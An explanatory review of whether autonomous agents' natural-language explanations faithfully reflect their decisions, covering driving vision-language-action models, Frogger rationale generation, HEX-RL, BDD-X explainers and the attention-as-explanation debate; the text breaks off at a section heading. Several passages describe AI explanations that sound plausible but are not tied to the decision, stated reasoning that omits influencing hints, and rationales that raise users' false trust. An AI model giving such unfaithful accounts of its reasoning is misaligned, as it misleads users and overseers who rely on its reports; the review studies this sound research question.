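# How Autonomous Agents Explain Their Decisions in Words, and Whether the Explanations Are Faithful

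## What it means for an agent to explain a decision

An autonomous agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses its own actions based on what it observes. Driving systems, route planners and computer-controlled game characters are examples. Since the 1990s researchers have also built agents that give reasons for their actions in ordinary language, so that a passenger, an instructor or an engineer can follow what the agent does without reading its code or the numbers inside its neural network. It is usually harder to tell whether those reasons describe how the agent chose its action than whether they sound right.

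Picture a simulated car that comes up to a crosswalk, slows, and displays the words "slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross". It takes four questions to check that short sentence:

- Is there a pedestrian at the crosswalk?
- Does the car slow down?
- Would the car have slowed without the pedestrian?
- Did the sentence play any part in the slowing?

A simulator is the program that generates the road, the traffic and the camera images. It stores every position and speed, so anyone can look up whether the pedestrian is there and whether the car slows. Finding out whether the pedestrian mattered requires deleting the pedestrian and running the scene again, because the car might slow at every crosswalk, or might have been following another car that braked. It is harder to find out whether the sentence played any part in the decision. Even if the car slows only because of the pedestrian,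 its network may have computed the braking from the camera image alone, in which case the sentence describes the decision correctly but did not contribute to it.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same example and calls it a "double promise": that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. Either promise can fail while the other holds. For example, if a car braked because its own text mentioned a pedestrian who was never there, the stated reason would be false but would still have contributed to the braking. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving systems, separates whether an account of the scene is accurate from whether the planner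 uses it, because a planner can ignore an accurate account or rely on a mistaken one.

### Policies, paths and scores

A policy is the rule or trained network that maps an agent's observations to its actions. In a game, an action may be a single key press. In most recent driving systems, it is a trajectory, the sequence of future positions that the system plans for the car. A vision-language-action model, "driving model" for short, takes camera images and text and outputs both language and a trajectory. Before the trajectory, many of these models write out their stated reasoning, which many papers call chain-of-thought.

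Driving models usually learn in two stages, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Engineers first train the network to copy recorded expert driving. Training on example outputs like this is called supervised fine-tuning when the network already has some general competence. Many teams then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs according to how good they are.

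The commonest score for a trajectory is the average displacement error, or ADE. Take the planned position pₜ and the recorded driver's position qₜ at each of T future moments, measure the distance between them, and average:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖

A plan that runs one metre to the left of the recorded path at every point has an ADE of one metre. ADE is easy to compute, but it leaves out much of what makes a plan good or bad. Yang and colleagues point out that two plans can have the same error even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. A safe plan also scores badly if it differs from what the recorded driver did. In tests of explanations, researchers often use ADE to compare two trajectories from the same model, before and after some change. The error then measures how far the change moved the plan, not whether it made the plan better or worse.

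Displacement error against a recorded drive is an open-loop score, which means it scores a planned path without executing it. In closed loop, the plan moves the car, and the car's new position determines what the cameras show next, so small errors can build on each other. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test on ordinary turns at junctions. The plans of four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict open-loop rule, but in closed loop the same models passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more relaxed. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry, toward whichever side a model handled worse, made it fail a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

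Open-loop scores have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between a newer composite open-loop score and a closed-loop driving score across eight driving methods, though earlier work had found no reliable relation for plain displacement error. Eight methods is a small sample, and a score can rank models roughly correctly without showing that none of them turns reliably.

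Simulators also differ in how they produce their scenes. CARLA, which much driving research uses, draws them with a game engine, while the three simulators in the turning study rebuild them from recordings of real drives. Other experiments use such recordings directly, without a simulator, so the car cannot leave the path that the human driver took.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from research on language-processing systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier papers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the system's output.

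Their example of the gap is a common design in which one network makes the decision and a second component, trained on explanations people wrote, then produces a sentence about it. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate process composes it after the action is fixed. The second component learns what people say about similar situations, and nothing in its training ties the sentence to the first network's computation. If it has access only to the situation and the action, and not to how the first network chose, its output is a rationalization, though it may be a very good one and may even be right by chance.

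Post-hoc explanations can do better than this when the explaining process has some access to the policy. The process might re-run the policy on altered inputs, or train a surrogate model, a simpler and readable imitation of the policy, and explain that instead. Researchers usually check a surrogate's fidelity, the share of decisions on which it matches the policy. High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if systems that make the same decisions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind much of the field and do not try to defend it.

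Stating reasoning before an action is only weak evidence that the reasoning led to the action, though it looks more promising than explaining the action afterwards. In some driving models, a separate component produces the trajectory, and Tang and colleagues warn that the text can then look like the reasoning behind a path that the component chose without it. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier advised testing any claim that a system is "inherently" interpretable in the same way as post-hoc methods.

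Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer.

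They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misdescribes the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of situations.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

An autonomous car's stated reasons can match its driving even if they don't influence it. Suppose a tester reviews a thousand drives and finds that the text and trajectory agree every time. The car brakes when it outputs "pedestrian" and continues when it outputs "clear road". The camera image could account for this agreement. One part of the network could turn the image into a sentence while another turns it into a path, and the two would match because both start from the same image.

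The notation for a policy with stated reasoning makes the loophole visible. Write o for the observation, z for the text and a for the action. The model produces text and action with probability

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

First it writes z given o, then it picks a given both z and o. The observation appears in the second factor as well, so the image has its own route to the action, and training may leave the network leaning on that route and hardly at all on z. (Text can also leave out what did matter: among 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a language model, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts 11.8% with no acknowledgement of it in either the reasoning or the answer.)

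### What an intervention adds

An intervention is a deliberate change to one input, or to the stated reasoning, with everything else held fixed. The altered situation is a counterfactual. At the crosswalk, the two obvious changes test different parts of the sentence.

One test is to remove the pedestrian. A simulator can leave the pedestrian out, but with recorded real drives, which Manalu and colleagues use, researchers have to edit the camera frames to erase the object, its shadow and its reflections. The model then writes new text and plans a new path. If the car no longer slows, the pedestrian affected the decision, but this does not show that the sentence did. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its own. They argue that for its reasons to be faithful,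 the car must stay in its lane once the tree is gone. That seems right as a requirement, but a policy that could see the tree would meet it even if it ignored its own text.

Isolating the effect of the words requires editing the text while leaving the images unchanged. Manalu and colleagues take the reasoning that a model has just written, change the decision in it, and have the same model plan a path from the edited version. For example, they replace "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the way is clear and the car should keep its speed. If the path barely changes, the meaning of the sentence had little effect on it.

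Such a test needs a control, because a network may react to any change in its input, even one that keeps the meaning. The experimenters therefore also feed in a paraphrase and subtract the movement it causes from the movement caused by the altered decision, which isolates the effect of the meaning. Tang and colleagues add that the edited text must be something the model could plausibly have written, or the test only shows how the model handles nonsense. They also say the experimenter should look for the right kind of change. For example, new text about yielding should alter whether the car yields, but it need not move every point of the path by a predictable amount.

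### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues turn these ideas into two definitions. They treat a driving model as a chain that goes from the image to a description of the scene, then to a justification, a named manoeuvre such as "lane keeping", and finally a trajectory.

A policy is mechanistically faithful if it computes the action through the words of its explanation. Only interventions can establish this. For example, if researchers replace "lane keeping" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the image must have no separate path to the action that could keep the car in its lane.

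Behavioural faithfulness asks for less: that scene, words and action be consistent with one another, which an observer can judge from recorded outputs. The paper specifies five checks. The description must fit the image, the justification must fit the description, the manoeuvre must fit the justification, and the trajectory must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. A single failure makes the whole account inconsistent. (The same paper trains a critic network, Pinocchio, to make these judgements.)

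The paper argues that if the judge of consistency is perfect, a mechanistically faithful policy will always pass the consistency checks, so failing one shows that the explanation is unfaithful. Passing them does not prove faithfulness, because a policy can pass every check while computing its trajectory along a path that bypasses the text. The text is then a rationalization, even though it came before the trajectory.

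Taken literally, the mechanistic definition requires a car to plan its path from the words "turn right" alone, but a car can't locate the kerb from those words. A usable driving model has to look at the road while it acts on its reasons. So it makes more sense to ask how much of the action depends on the words than whether all of it does, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Papers also use the term "behavioral faithfulness" differently. Manalu and colleagues apply it to their intervention tests, while Foutter and colleagues reserve it for what one can judge without intervening.

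### The first agents that answered questions

Explanation by intervention is older than any of these networks. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes Debrief, an addition to a simulated fighter pilot that let a user ask after a mission why the pilot had done something. Debrief recalled the situation, removed its features one at a time, and re-ran the pilot's decision procedure with the simulator disconnected. If the pilot then chose differently, Debrief included the removed feature in its explanation. Explaining the decision to start using weapons took seven re-runs: two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it did. The explanation was post-hoc, but it had a claim to faithfulness because Debrief tested the same procedure that had made the decision, though it could miss decisions that depended on something being absent.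 US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried it found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe a simpler scheme in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit that work with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence". A trainee reviewing a finished mission clicked on a soldier and picked a question from a menu, and the program filled in a sentence template from its log without re-running any decisions. It could report that a platoon had to secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but it could not explain why, because the programmers had coded the order of the steps without the reason for it.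 Early versions also explained what smaller groups of soldiers were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep trainees' attention on the platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

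## A Frogger agent that gives the reasons a human player would give

Debrief produced its explanations by re-running the program that had acted, and Full Spectrum Command produced its by reading the program's log. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (2017) deliberately dropped this link to the program. In *Rationalization*, they set out to explain an agent's action "as if a human had performed" it. The explanation has to fit the situation and sound like something a player would say, but it does not have to describe how the agent chose the action.

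They tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. The agent learned to play by tabular Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. Its policy is a table of numbers. Each number, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the agent makes move a in situation s. In each situation, the agent makes the move with the highest number. The group chose Frogger partly because agents that learn this way do not play like people, and ordinary users would not know how they decide.

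### From a player's voice to a sentence

No collection of game moves paired with players' reasons existed, so Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues made one for their second study, reported in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). They built a version of Frogger that pauses for ten seconds after every move and turns on the player's microphone. The player says why they made the move. Speech recognition software transcribes the answer, and the program stores it with the board and the move. Players can correct the transcript immediately, and again after the game while they step through a replay. Sixty people recruited online supplied more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons.

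An encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation, then learns to turn the state of the game into a sentence. The program writes the board as a string of symbols, one for each object on the grid, and adds the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. The encoder compresses this string into vectors of numbers. The decoder produces the sentence word by word, weighting parts of the input differently for each word. The string describes the game and the move but contains no Q-values, so it doesn't show how the policy chose the move, although the papers describe the process as translating the agent's "internal state" into language.

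The first study used much less speech, with 225 pairs from 12 players. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that each produce sentences for one kind of event. Which rule applies depends on the board before the move, the move itself and the board after it. The researchers generated sentences for every combination of these three, trained the network on most of them and held back a fifth for testing.

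With the artificial sentences, the researchers had correct answers to score the network against. For each sentence the network produced, they found the most similar sentence the grammar could produce and checked whether it came from the right rule. It did 69–80% of the time on three boards with different amounts of traffic and logs. Always choosing the most common rule was right 17–20% of the time, and choosing sentences at random was never right.

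These scores show that the network learned what a player would say in a given situation. They are not evidence about the agent's policy, because the rules came from people's speech. The network even received the board as it stood after the move, which the agent had not seen when it chose.

### Explanations that see more than the agent

The Q-learning agent played well when it could see only a 7×7 window around the frog. In the second study, one version of the sentence generator had the same window (the "focused view") and another had the whole board (the "complete view"). For one move to the right, the focused version's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front. The complete version's explanation was that the frog had moved "to be more centered", which would leave more time to react to cars from either side. For a move on the river, the complete version generated the explanation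 that the frog would jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen". The speech recogniser had presumably transcribed "log" as "law" during data collection, and the network learned the error.

Looking back on the project in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write that they expected the complete view to use information the agent was not considering. An explanation that cites a log outside the agent's window must be wrong about the agent. The focused view prevents this error by restricting explanations to things that could have affected the agent's decision, but it does not identify which of them did.

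### What the raters judged

In the first study, 53 people imagined that they were stranded under a protective dome, relying on three robots to fetch food. The robots made identical moves across a Frogger board with new graphics. One gave rationalizations, one announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed only utility numbers. After watching each robot succeed and fail, participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were. The rationalizing robot ranked higher than each of the others by a statistically significant margin. One participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

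The second study split 128 people into two groups, one for each view of the board. Everyone watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one drawn at random from the players' corpus, and one from the corpus that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether each explanation:

- made them confident in the character's ability to do its task
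- looked as if a human had made it
- adequately justified the action
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did

Both versions of the network beat the random explanations on all four questions, by an estimated 1.9 points. The hand-picked human explanations beat both versions. Ehsan and colleagues admit that random sentences are a low baseline and that beating them mainly shows the output isn't nonsense.

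Another 65 people compared the two views. Most preferred the complete view, whose explanations could cite things the Q-learning agent would never have seen. They favoured it by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected.

However, the moves in both comparisons came from human players, who could see the whole board. The network, which was trained on human reasons, was therefore explaining human moves, which is easier than explaining a machine's. The raters did not see its explanations of the odd moves that a learned policy sometimes makes, which are the ones users most need explained.

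In their written comments, some raters judged the explanations by whether they would have given the same reasons themselves, which is a test of plausibility. Others took the explanations to show how the agent made its decisions. One person preferred the complete view because it would reveal the steps that led to a mistake, so they could "fix a problem within that reasoning". But a Q-learning agent doesn't reason in such steps. It picks its moves from a table, and rewriting the generator's sentences would not change that table.

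### The case for deliberate rationalization

The researchers acknowledge in the second paper that a rationale justifies an action the way a person would, and may not show how the agent decided. They also replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older term suggests making excuses.

They argue that humans often lack conscious access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up plausible reasons when asked, yet others still learn something from the answer. Rationales are also fast to generate, since each takes one pass through a network without re-running the policy. Non-experts can understand them immediately. The method works for any agent whose situations and actions can be written as strings, and designers can add a more accurate explanation where users need one.

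People can often guess each other's reasons because they want and notice similar things. The comparison between the agent and people seems weakest on this point, which is the one that matters most. The group picked Frogger partly because a learning algorithm does not play it as a person would, so a human player's reasons are a poor guide to the algorithm's.

A better argument comes from the design of the policy. A truthful answer from a Q-learning agent might be that the move had the highest Q-value, which would not help anyone. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Who in XAI* that the agent does not retain why it came to value one move over another. If no reason is stored, it may seem unfair to criticize the explanation for failing to report it.

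A program in the style of Debrief could still find out what the decision depended on. It could delete a car from the 7×7 window, look up the altered board in the table and check whether a different move now has the highest number. This takes a single lookup if training covered that board. An explanation such as "it moved right because of the car on its left" would be as easy to read as a rationale and nearly as quick to produce, but it would lack the personality that participants liked.

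### The same sentence for any reason

The main objection to rationales follows from the order of events. The agent picks an action a after observing o, and a separate generator g then writes the text z:

π(a | o) · g(z | o, a)

The policy π appears only in the first factor. If another agent makes the same move on the same board for a different reason, g will produce the same sentences with the same probabilities. Suppose one agent moves right because it has learned that the cars on its left are deadly. A second agent has learned nothing, so its table is full of zeros, and it moves right whenever there is a tie. Both moves would get the same explanation about cars to the left and in front. That explanation makes the broken agent sound as competent as the working one, and a user who trusts it more after reading the explanation has no good reason to.

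The 2024 study comes close to demonstrating this. It repeated the three-robot design with 96 students from an AI course and 83 people without any AI background, and all three robots replayed the same moves from one Q-learning agent. Across five questions, including ones about confidence and intelligence, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave rationales as for the one that announced its actions. Since the robots made the same moves, their words must account for the difference. Some of those words were not about the moves, including "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", a line that participants enjoyed.

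The study has limits as evidence of misplaced trust. Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so nobody could answer that all three were equally capable. On confidence, people without an AI background showed no statistically detectable preference for rationales over plain announcements. The study also did not test whether anyone relied on a robot when they shouldn't have. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though with language models that answer exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It found that both reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased users' false trust compared with no explanation.

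Faithful information can mislead people too. The robot that displayed unlabelled Q-values was showing the numbers that determined its moves. The AI students found it harder to understand than the robot that announced its actions, but ranked it as more intelligent. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses this result to show that explanations can create unwarranted trust even when nobody intends to deceive. A user who learns what Q-values are can check them against the robot's choices, but no training would let a user check a rationale that way. The 2024 paper acknowledges that rationales don't help someone who needs to know the mechanism, for example to debug it, and suggests letting users expand the sentences to see the Q-values underneath.

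### A text-game agent that reports its own attention

Riedl also worked on an agent whose explanations do come from its policy. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, which plays text adventures such as *Zork*. As it explores, it builds a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form ⟨player, has, bottle⟩. The policy assigns attention weights to these facts when it chooses an action, and templates turn the facts with the largest weights into sentences. When the agent opened a bottle in a kitchen, it explained that it was in the kitchen, that it had the bottle and that the bottle was "interactable".

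Forty people compared such explanations with ones built from the most heavily weighted words in the game's own text. For the bottle, the text-based method picked out a sack smelling of hot peppers. Majorities preferred the graph explanations for confidence, human-likeness and understandability, which are three of the four qualities in the Frogger ratings. Answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so they may largely reflect a single overall impression. Both kinds of explanation came from attention weights, so the study cannot show how either compares with a rationale. Researchers have, however, compared rationalizing and introspective explainers for driving networks.

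HEX-RL has a better claim to faithfulness than the Frogger generator because its attention weights are part of the calculation that selects the action. They are not the whole of it. The agent makes its choice from a vector

v = q + Σ αᵢ gᵢ

where the gᵢ represent four parts of the graph and the αᵢ are the weights that the explanation reports. The first term, q, already contains the game's text and the entire graph, so a fact can influence the action without appearing in the explanation. The paper does not remove a highly weighted fact to see whether the action changes.

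HEX-RL also produces longer explanations, which justify a step by what it later makes possible, such as taking an egg so that it can be opened. It writes these after the game, using hundreds of saved playthroughs. One of the filters that select the important steps is a language model trained on transcripts of human players, which favours steps a person would be likely to take. Peng and colleagues added this filter hoping to make the explanations more natural, and raters found that the filtered versions were easier to understand and inspired more confidence.

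## A driving network explained by a second network

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) drew the comparison between rationalizing and introspective explainers in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They trained one neural network to drive and a second to explain the first one's driving. They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the driving network's internal state. The Frogger sentence generator never received the internal state of the agent it explained. To get introspective explanations, they made the second network attend to the same parts of the road as the first.

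The study used dashboard-camera video recorded while people drove real cars, mostly in cities. The driving network learned to predict what the driver did. It never controlled a car, so all its results are open loop.

### The controller and its attention map

The driving network, or controller, is the policy. At each step it takes the latest four camera frames and passes them through five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns in small patches of an image. This produces a grid of 12 × 20 regions, each described by 64 numbers. The controller then assigns every region i a weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Laid over the image, they form the attention map. The controller multiplies each region's numbers xᵢ by its weight and adds up the results:

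y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to y. A recurrent network processes y together with its memory of earlier frames, and further layers turn the result into an acceleration and a change of course.

Training rewards the controller for matching the human driver. An optional penalty makes it concentrate its attention on fewer regions, which makes the attention map easier to read but the driving slightly less accurate. At the setting that gave the best explanations, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. Both errors are large, about the same size as comfortable braking, which is roughly 2 to 3.

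### Aligning the two networks

After training the controller, the researchers froze it and trained the second network, a video-to-text model, to describe and explain its actions. This model receives a summary of each frame along with the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. For each word it writes, it assigns a weight to every frame. It writes a description first and then a reason, such as "the car slows down" and "because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red". Like the Frogger rationales, these explanations are post-hoc.

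Kim and colleagues tried two ways of tying the explanation to the controller. In strong alignment, the text model has no attention map of its own for the image and works directly from the controller's vectors y. In weak alignment, it makes its own map, and training penalizes it for departing from the controller's. If cₜᵢ is the controller's weight for region i at time t, and eₜᵢ is the text model's, the alignment loss is

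L = λ Σₜ Σᵢ cₜᵢ (log cₜᵢ − log eₜᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two maps, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much alignment counts in training. It is zero when the maps are identical and grows quickly when the text model gives little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily. If the controller gives a traffic light a weight of 0.5 and the text model gives it 0.05, that region adds about 1.15 to the sum.

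Setting λ to zero gives the version the paper calls a rationalization. This version had more access to the policy than the Frogger generator, because it still used the controller's image features and two outputs. The experiment therefore tests the effect of aligning the maps but not the effect of having access to the policy.

### Sentences from imaginary driving instructors

Kim and colleagues built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X) dataset to train the text model. It has 26,228 annotations of 6,984 videos, which cover over 77 hours of driving. The videos last about 40 seconds each and contain 3.8 annotated actions on average.

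The annotators, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. They watched each video while imagining they were driving instructors. For each action, they marked when it began and ended, then typed what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. One worker wrote that the car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

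These sentences are annotators' guesses about a human driver they could not question. The controller played no part in the videos they watched. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the target sentences are post-hoc rationalizations, and that nobody could have collected true explanations of the controller to train on. The text model therefore learns to write what an onlooker would say about a person's driving, and then does the same for a network's driving.

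A check on the annotators also shows how much of a reason one can guess from the action alone. The researchers found 165 clips that two workers had described in identical words, and compared the two workers' reasons using CIDEr, a score that counts shared phrases and gives less weight to common ones. Reasons for the same clip scored 201, and reasons from different videos with the same description scored 137. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning the usual reason for each manoeuvre, without using any information about the road.

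### A difference of five clips

The researchers compared the generated reasons with those the annotators wrote for the same test videos. They also asked people to rate the reasons for 250 randomly chosen clips, and counted a reason as correct if at least two of three judges said it was.

| Version | CIDEr, no concentration penalty | CIDEr, with penalty | Reasons rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 62.0 | – | 64.0% |
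| Strong alignment | 62.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Weak alignment scored highest on both measures. But the best aligned versions used a controller trained with the concentration penalty, while the rationalization used one trained without it. With the same kind of controller, strong alignment gained 0.2 CIDEr points over rationalization, and weak alignment gained 2.2. Much of the apparent benefit of introspection may therefore come from the more concentrated attention. The paper gives only one score per version, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary with retraining.

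The human ratings are even closer. Weak alignment beat rationalization by 66% to 64%, or 165 clips to 160. A net difference of five clips is not significant at the usual 5% level in a paired test, regardless of how the two versions did on the other clips. Strong alignment, which ties the explanation most tightly to the controller, came last.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where something important could be, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that this may confuse the text model. If so, strong alignment received lower ratings because it followed the controller too closely. An onlooker would not mention a stop sign that isn't there, even if the controller had checked for one.

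Aligned explanations could still be more faithful than rationalizations despite these results. The judges rated whether a reason suited the clip, which measures plausibility, and Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as one in plausibility "from a human perspective". In one of their examples, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions gave the slow car in front as the reason, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right. The aligned reason is more likely to be faithful here if the attention map shows what influenced the controller's output.

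### Does attention show what mattered?

Researchers in language processing were arguing about the same assumption. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions about them. They first compared each word's attention weight with how sensitive the output was to that word and with how much the output changed when they deleted it. On film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings. They then held the rest of the network fixed and looked for different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the network had attended to "waste", but moving the attention to other words, chiefly "was", left the prediction unchanged.

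Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so substituting weights by hand, one text at a time, does not produce a rival model. They also argued that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one. For a fairer test, they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. The networks managed this, but their attention could not move as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's had.

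Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival network's weights. Ordinary attention had evidently learned something about which words were useful. They still concluded that the rival networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that attention can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes avoiding the problem by using methods designed to measure how important each input is.

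Neither side tested driving, and their results have different implications for Kim and colleagues' controller. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, about 0.65 on film reviews, in simpler networks that process each word separately. They suspected that recurrent layers mixed the words together before the network applied attention. The driving controller applies attention before its recurrent layer, so such mixing should affect its map less.

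But Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some networks did almost as well with equal weights on every word, and argued that attention cannot explain much in a network that doesn't need it. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, had built a forerunner of the controller. It predicted steering from recordings of real drives, and they compared it with the same network without attention. The average steering error was 2.52 degrees with attention and 2.58 without it on one dataset, and 4.15 either way on another. Attention clearly helped only on the third, where the error was 1.18 degrees with it and 1.57 without. Kim and Canny used the comparison to show that attention didn't reduce accuracy, but the same figures suggest that the network could often do about as well without it.

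They also ran the most direct test of the map, which was to group the highlighted parts of each image into patches, black out one patch at a time and re-run the controller. On the two datasets for which they give figures, 62% and 58% of the patches were spurious, meaning that blacking them out had no real effect on the steering. Kim and colleagues knew that such patches could be filtered out but left this for future work, so they aligned their explanations with unfiltered maps. The percentages can't be applied exactly to the later controller because it differs from the earlier one, but a good part of what the text model learned to attend to probably had no influence on the driving.

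The map also omits some inputs that influence the controller. The 2018 controller receives the car's motion and navigation information as well as images. Adding these inputs, and using four frames instead of one, cut the error in acceleration from 6.87 to 2.29. If the controller brakes because of the car's current speed, the map will not show this because it covers only the images.

Even a perfect map would show only where the controller attended. If a red light and a stopped truck fall in the same region, the map fits both "because the light is red" and "because the truck has stopped". The text model would have to choose between them based on what it learned from the annotators.

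### What later models did with BDD-X

BDD-X became a standard test for models that describe driving. In *ADAPT*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a single video network with two outputs, one for text and one for control signals such as speed. The network's reasons scored 102.6 on CIDEr, against 69.5 for weak alignment. People rated 90.3% of them correct, but these judges also saw the annotator's description of the action, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier 66%.

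Jin and colleagues also removed the control output and trained the network only to write captions, and it still scored 89.7. This version had no controller for its reasons to be faithful to. Yet those reasons scored 20 points higher than the introspective explanations, so a better video network is enough to raise the score.

Text-similarity scores are crude even as measures of whether a sentence is true. BLEU, the other common one, counts the word sequences that a sentence shares with a reference. If the reference is "because the light is red", then "because the light is green" matches four words out of five, while "since it must wait at the signal" matches only one, "the". The scores do better at comparing whole systems. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 models that answered questions about driving videos and found that BLEU and CIDEr had rank correlations of 0.84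 and 0.85 with human ratings. The paper's own trained judge reached 0.95. It compares a model's answer with human answers and has no access to the video or the model's internals, so it measures agreement with people more accurately but is no better at measuring faithfulness.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, showed that a model can score well on driving questions without seeing the road. They asked 12 models about recorded drives and replaced the camera images with black ones. Another language model graded the answers against detailed criteria. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with the images and 73.2 without them. Some other models' scores fell much more, but the grader clearly could not be relied on to detect answers that were not based on the scene.

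The older scores remain in use. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) evaluates models on BDD-X with BLEU, CIDEr and two similar measures. These scores are easy to compute, and they suit captioning, where the aim is to write what a person would write.

A better similarity score would not help test faithfulness, because the reference is the wrong thing to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-written answers to test faithfulness, since such answers reflect what people think a model should do, and an explanation also has to account for a model's mistakes. Suppose the controller brakes at a junction because of a shadow on the road, but the annotator has written "because the light is red". An explanation that mentioned the red light would get full marks, while a faithful one that mentioned the shadow would score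 close to zero.

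## A search-and-rescue agent explained through a decision tree

The explainers for Frogger and for recorded drives learned from people how to phrase reasons. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead take reasons from a readable decision tree trained to imitate the agent's policy. They find the part of the tree that applies to the current situation and have a language model turn it into an explanation. The tree is a surrogate model that plays no part in the agent's decisions, unlike the search tree that some planners build while deciding.

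Their main test takes place in a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, four across and five down. An engineer can clear rubble and a medic can rescue victims, some of whom lie under the rubble. On each turn, an agent either moves to a neighbouring room or does its special job. The two share what they find, but they know nothing about rooms that neither has visited. They follow one of three behaviours:

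- Search: visit every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone.
- Rescue: clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they turn up.
- Fixed: move in a set pattern and ignore everything else.

For most of the tests, the researchers wrote these behaviours as rules instead of training networks to produce them. They therefore knew the agent's actual goal and could check explanations against it rather than against an onlooker's guess. But these tests don't show how well the method would explain a neural network, which is the kind of policy it is meant for.

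### From a room to a sentence

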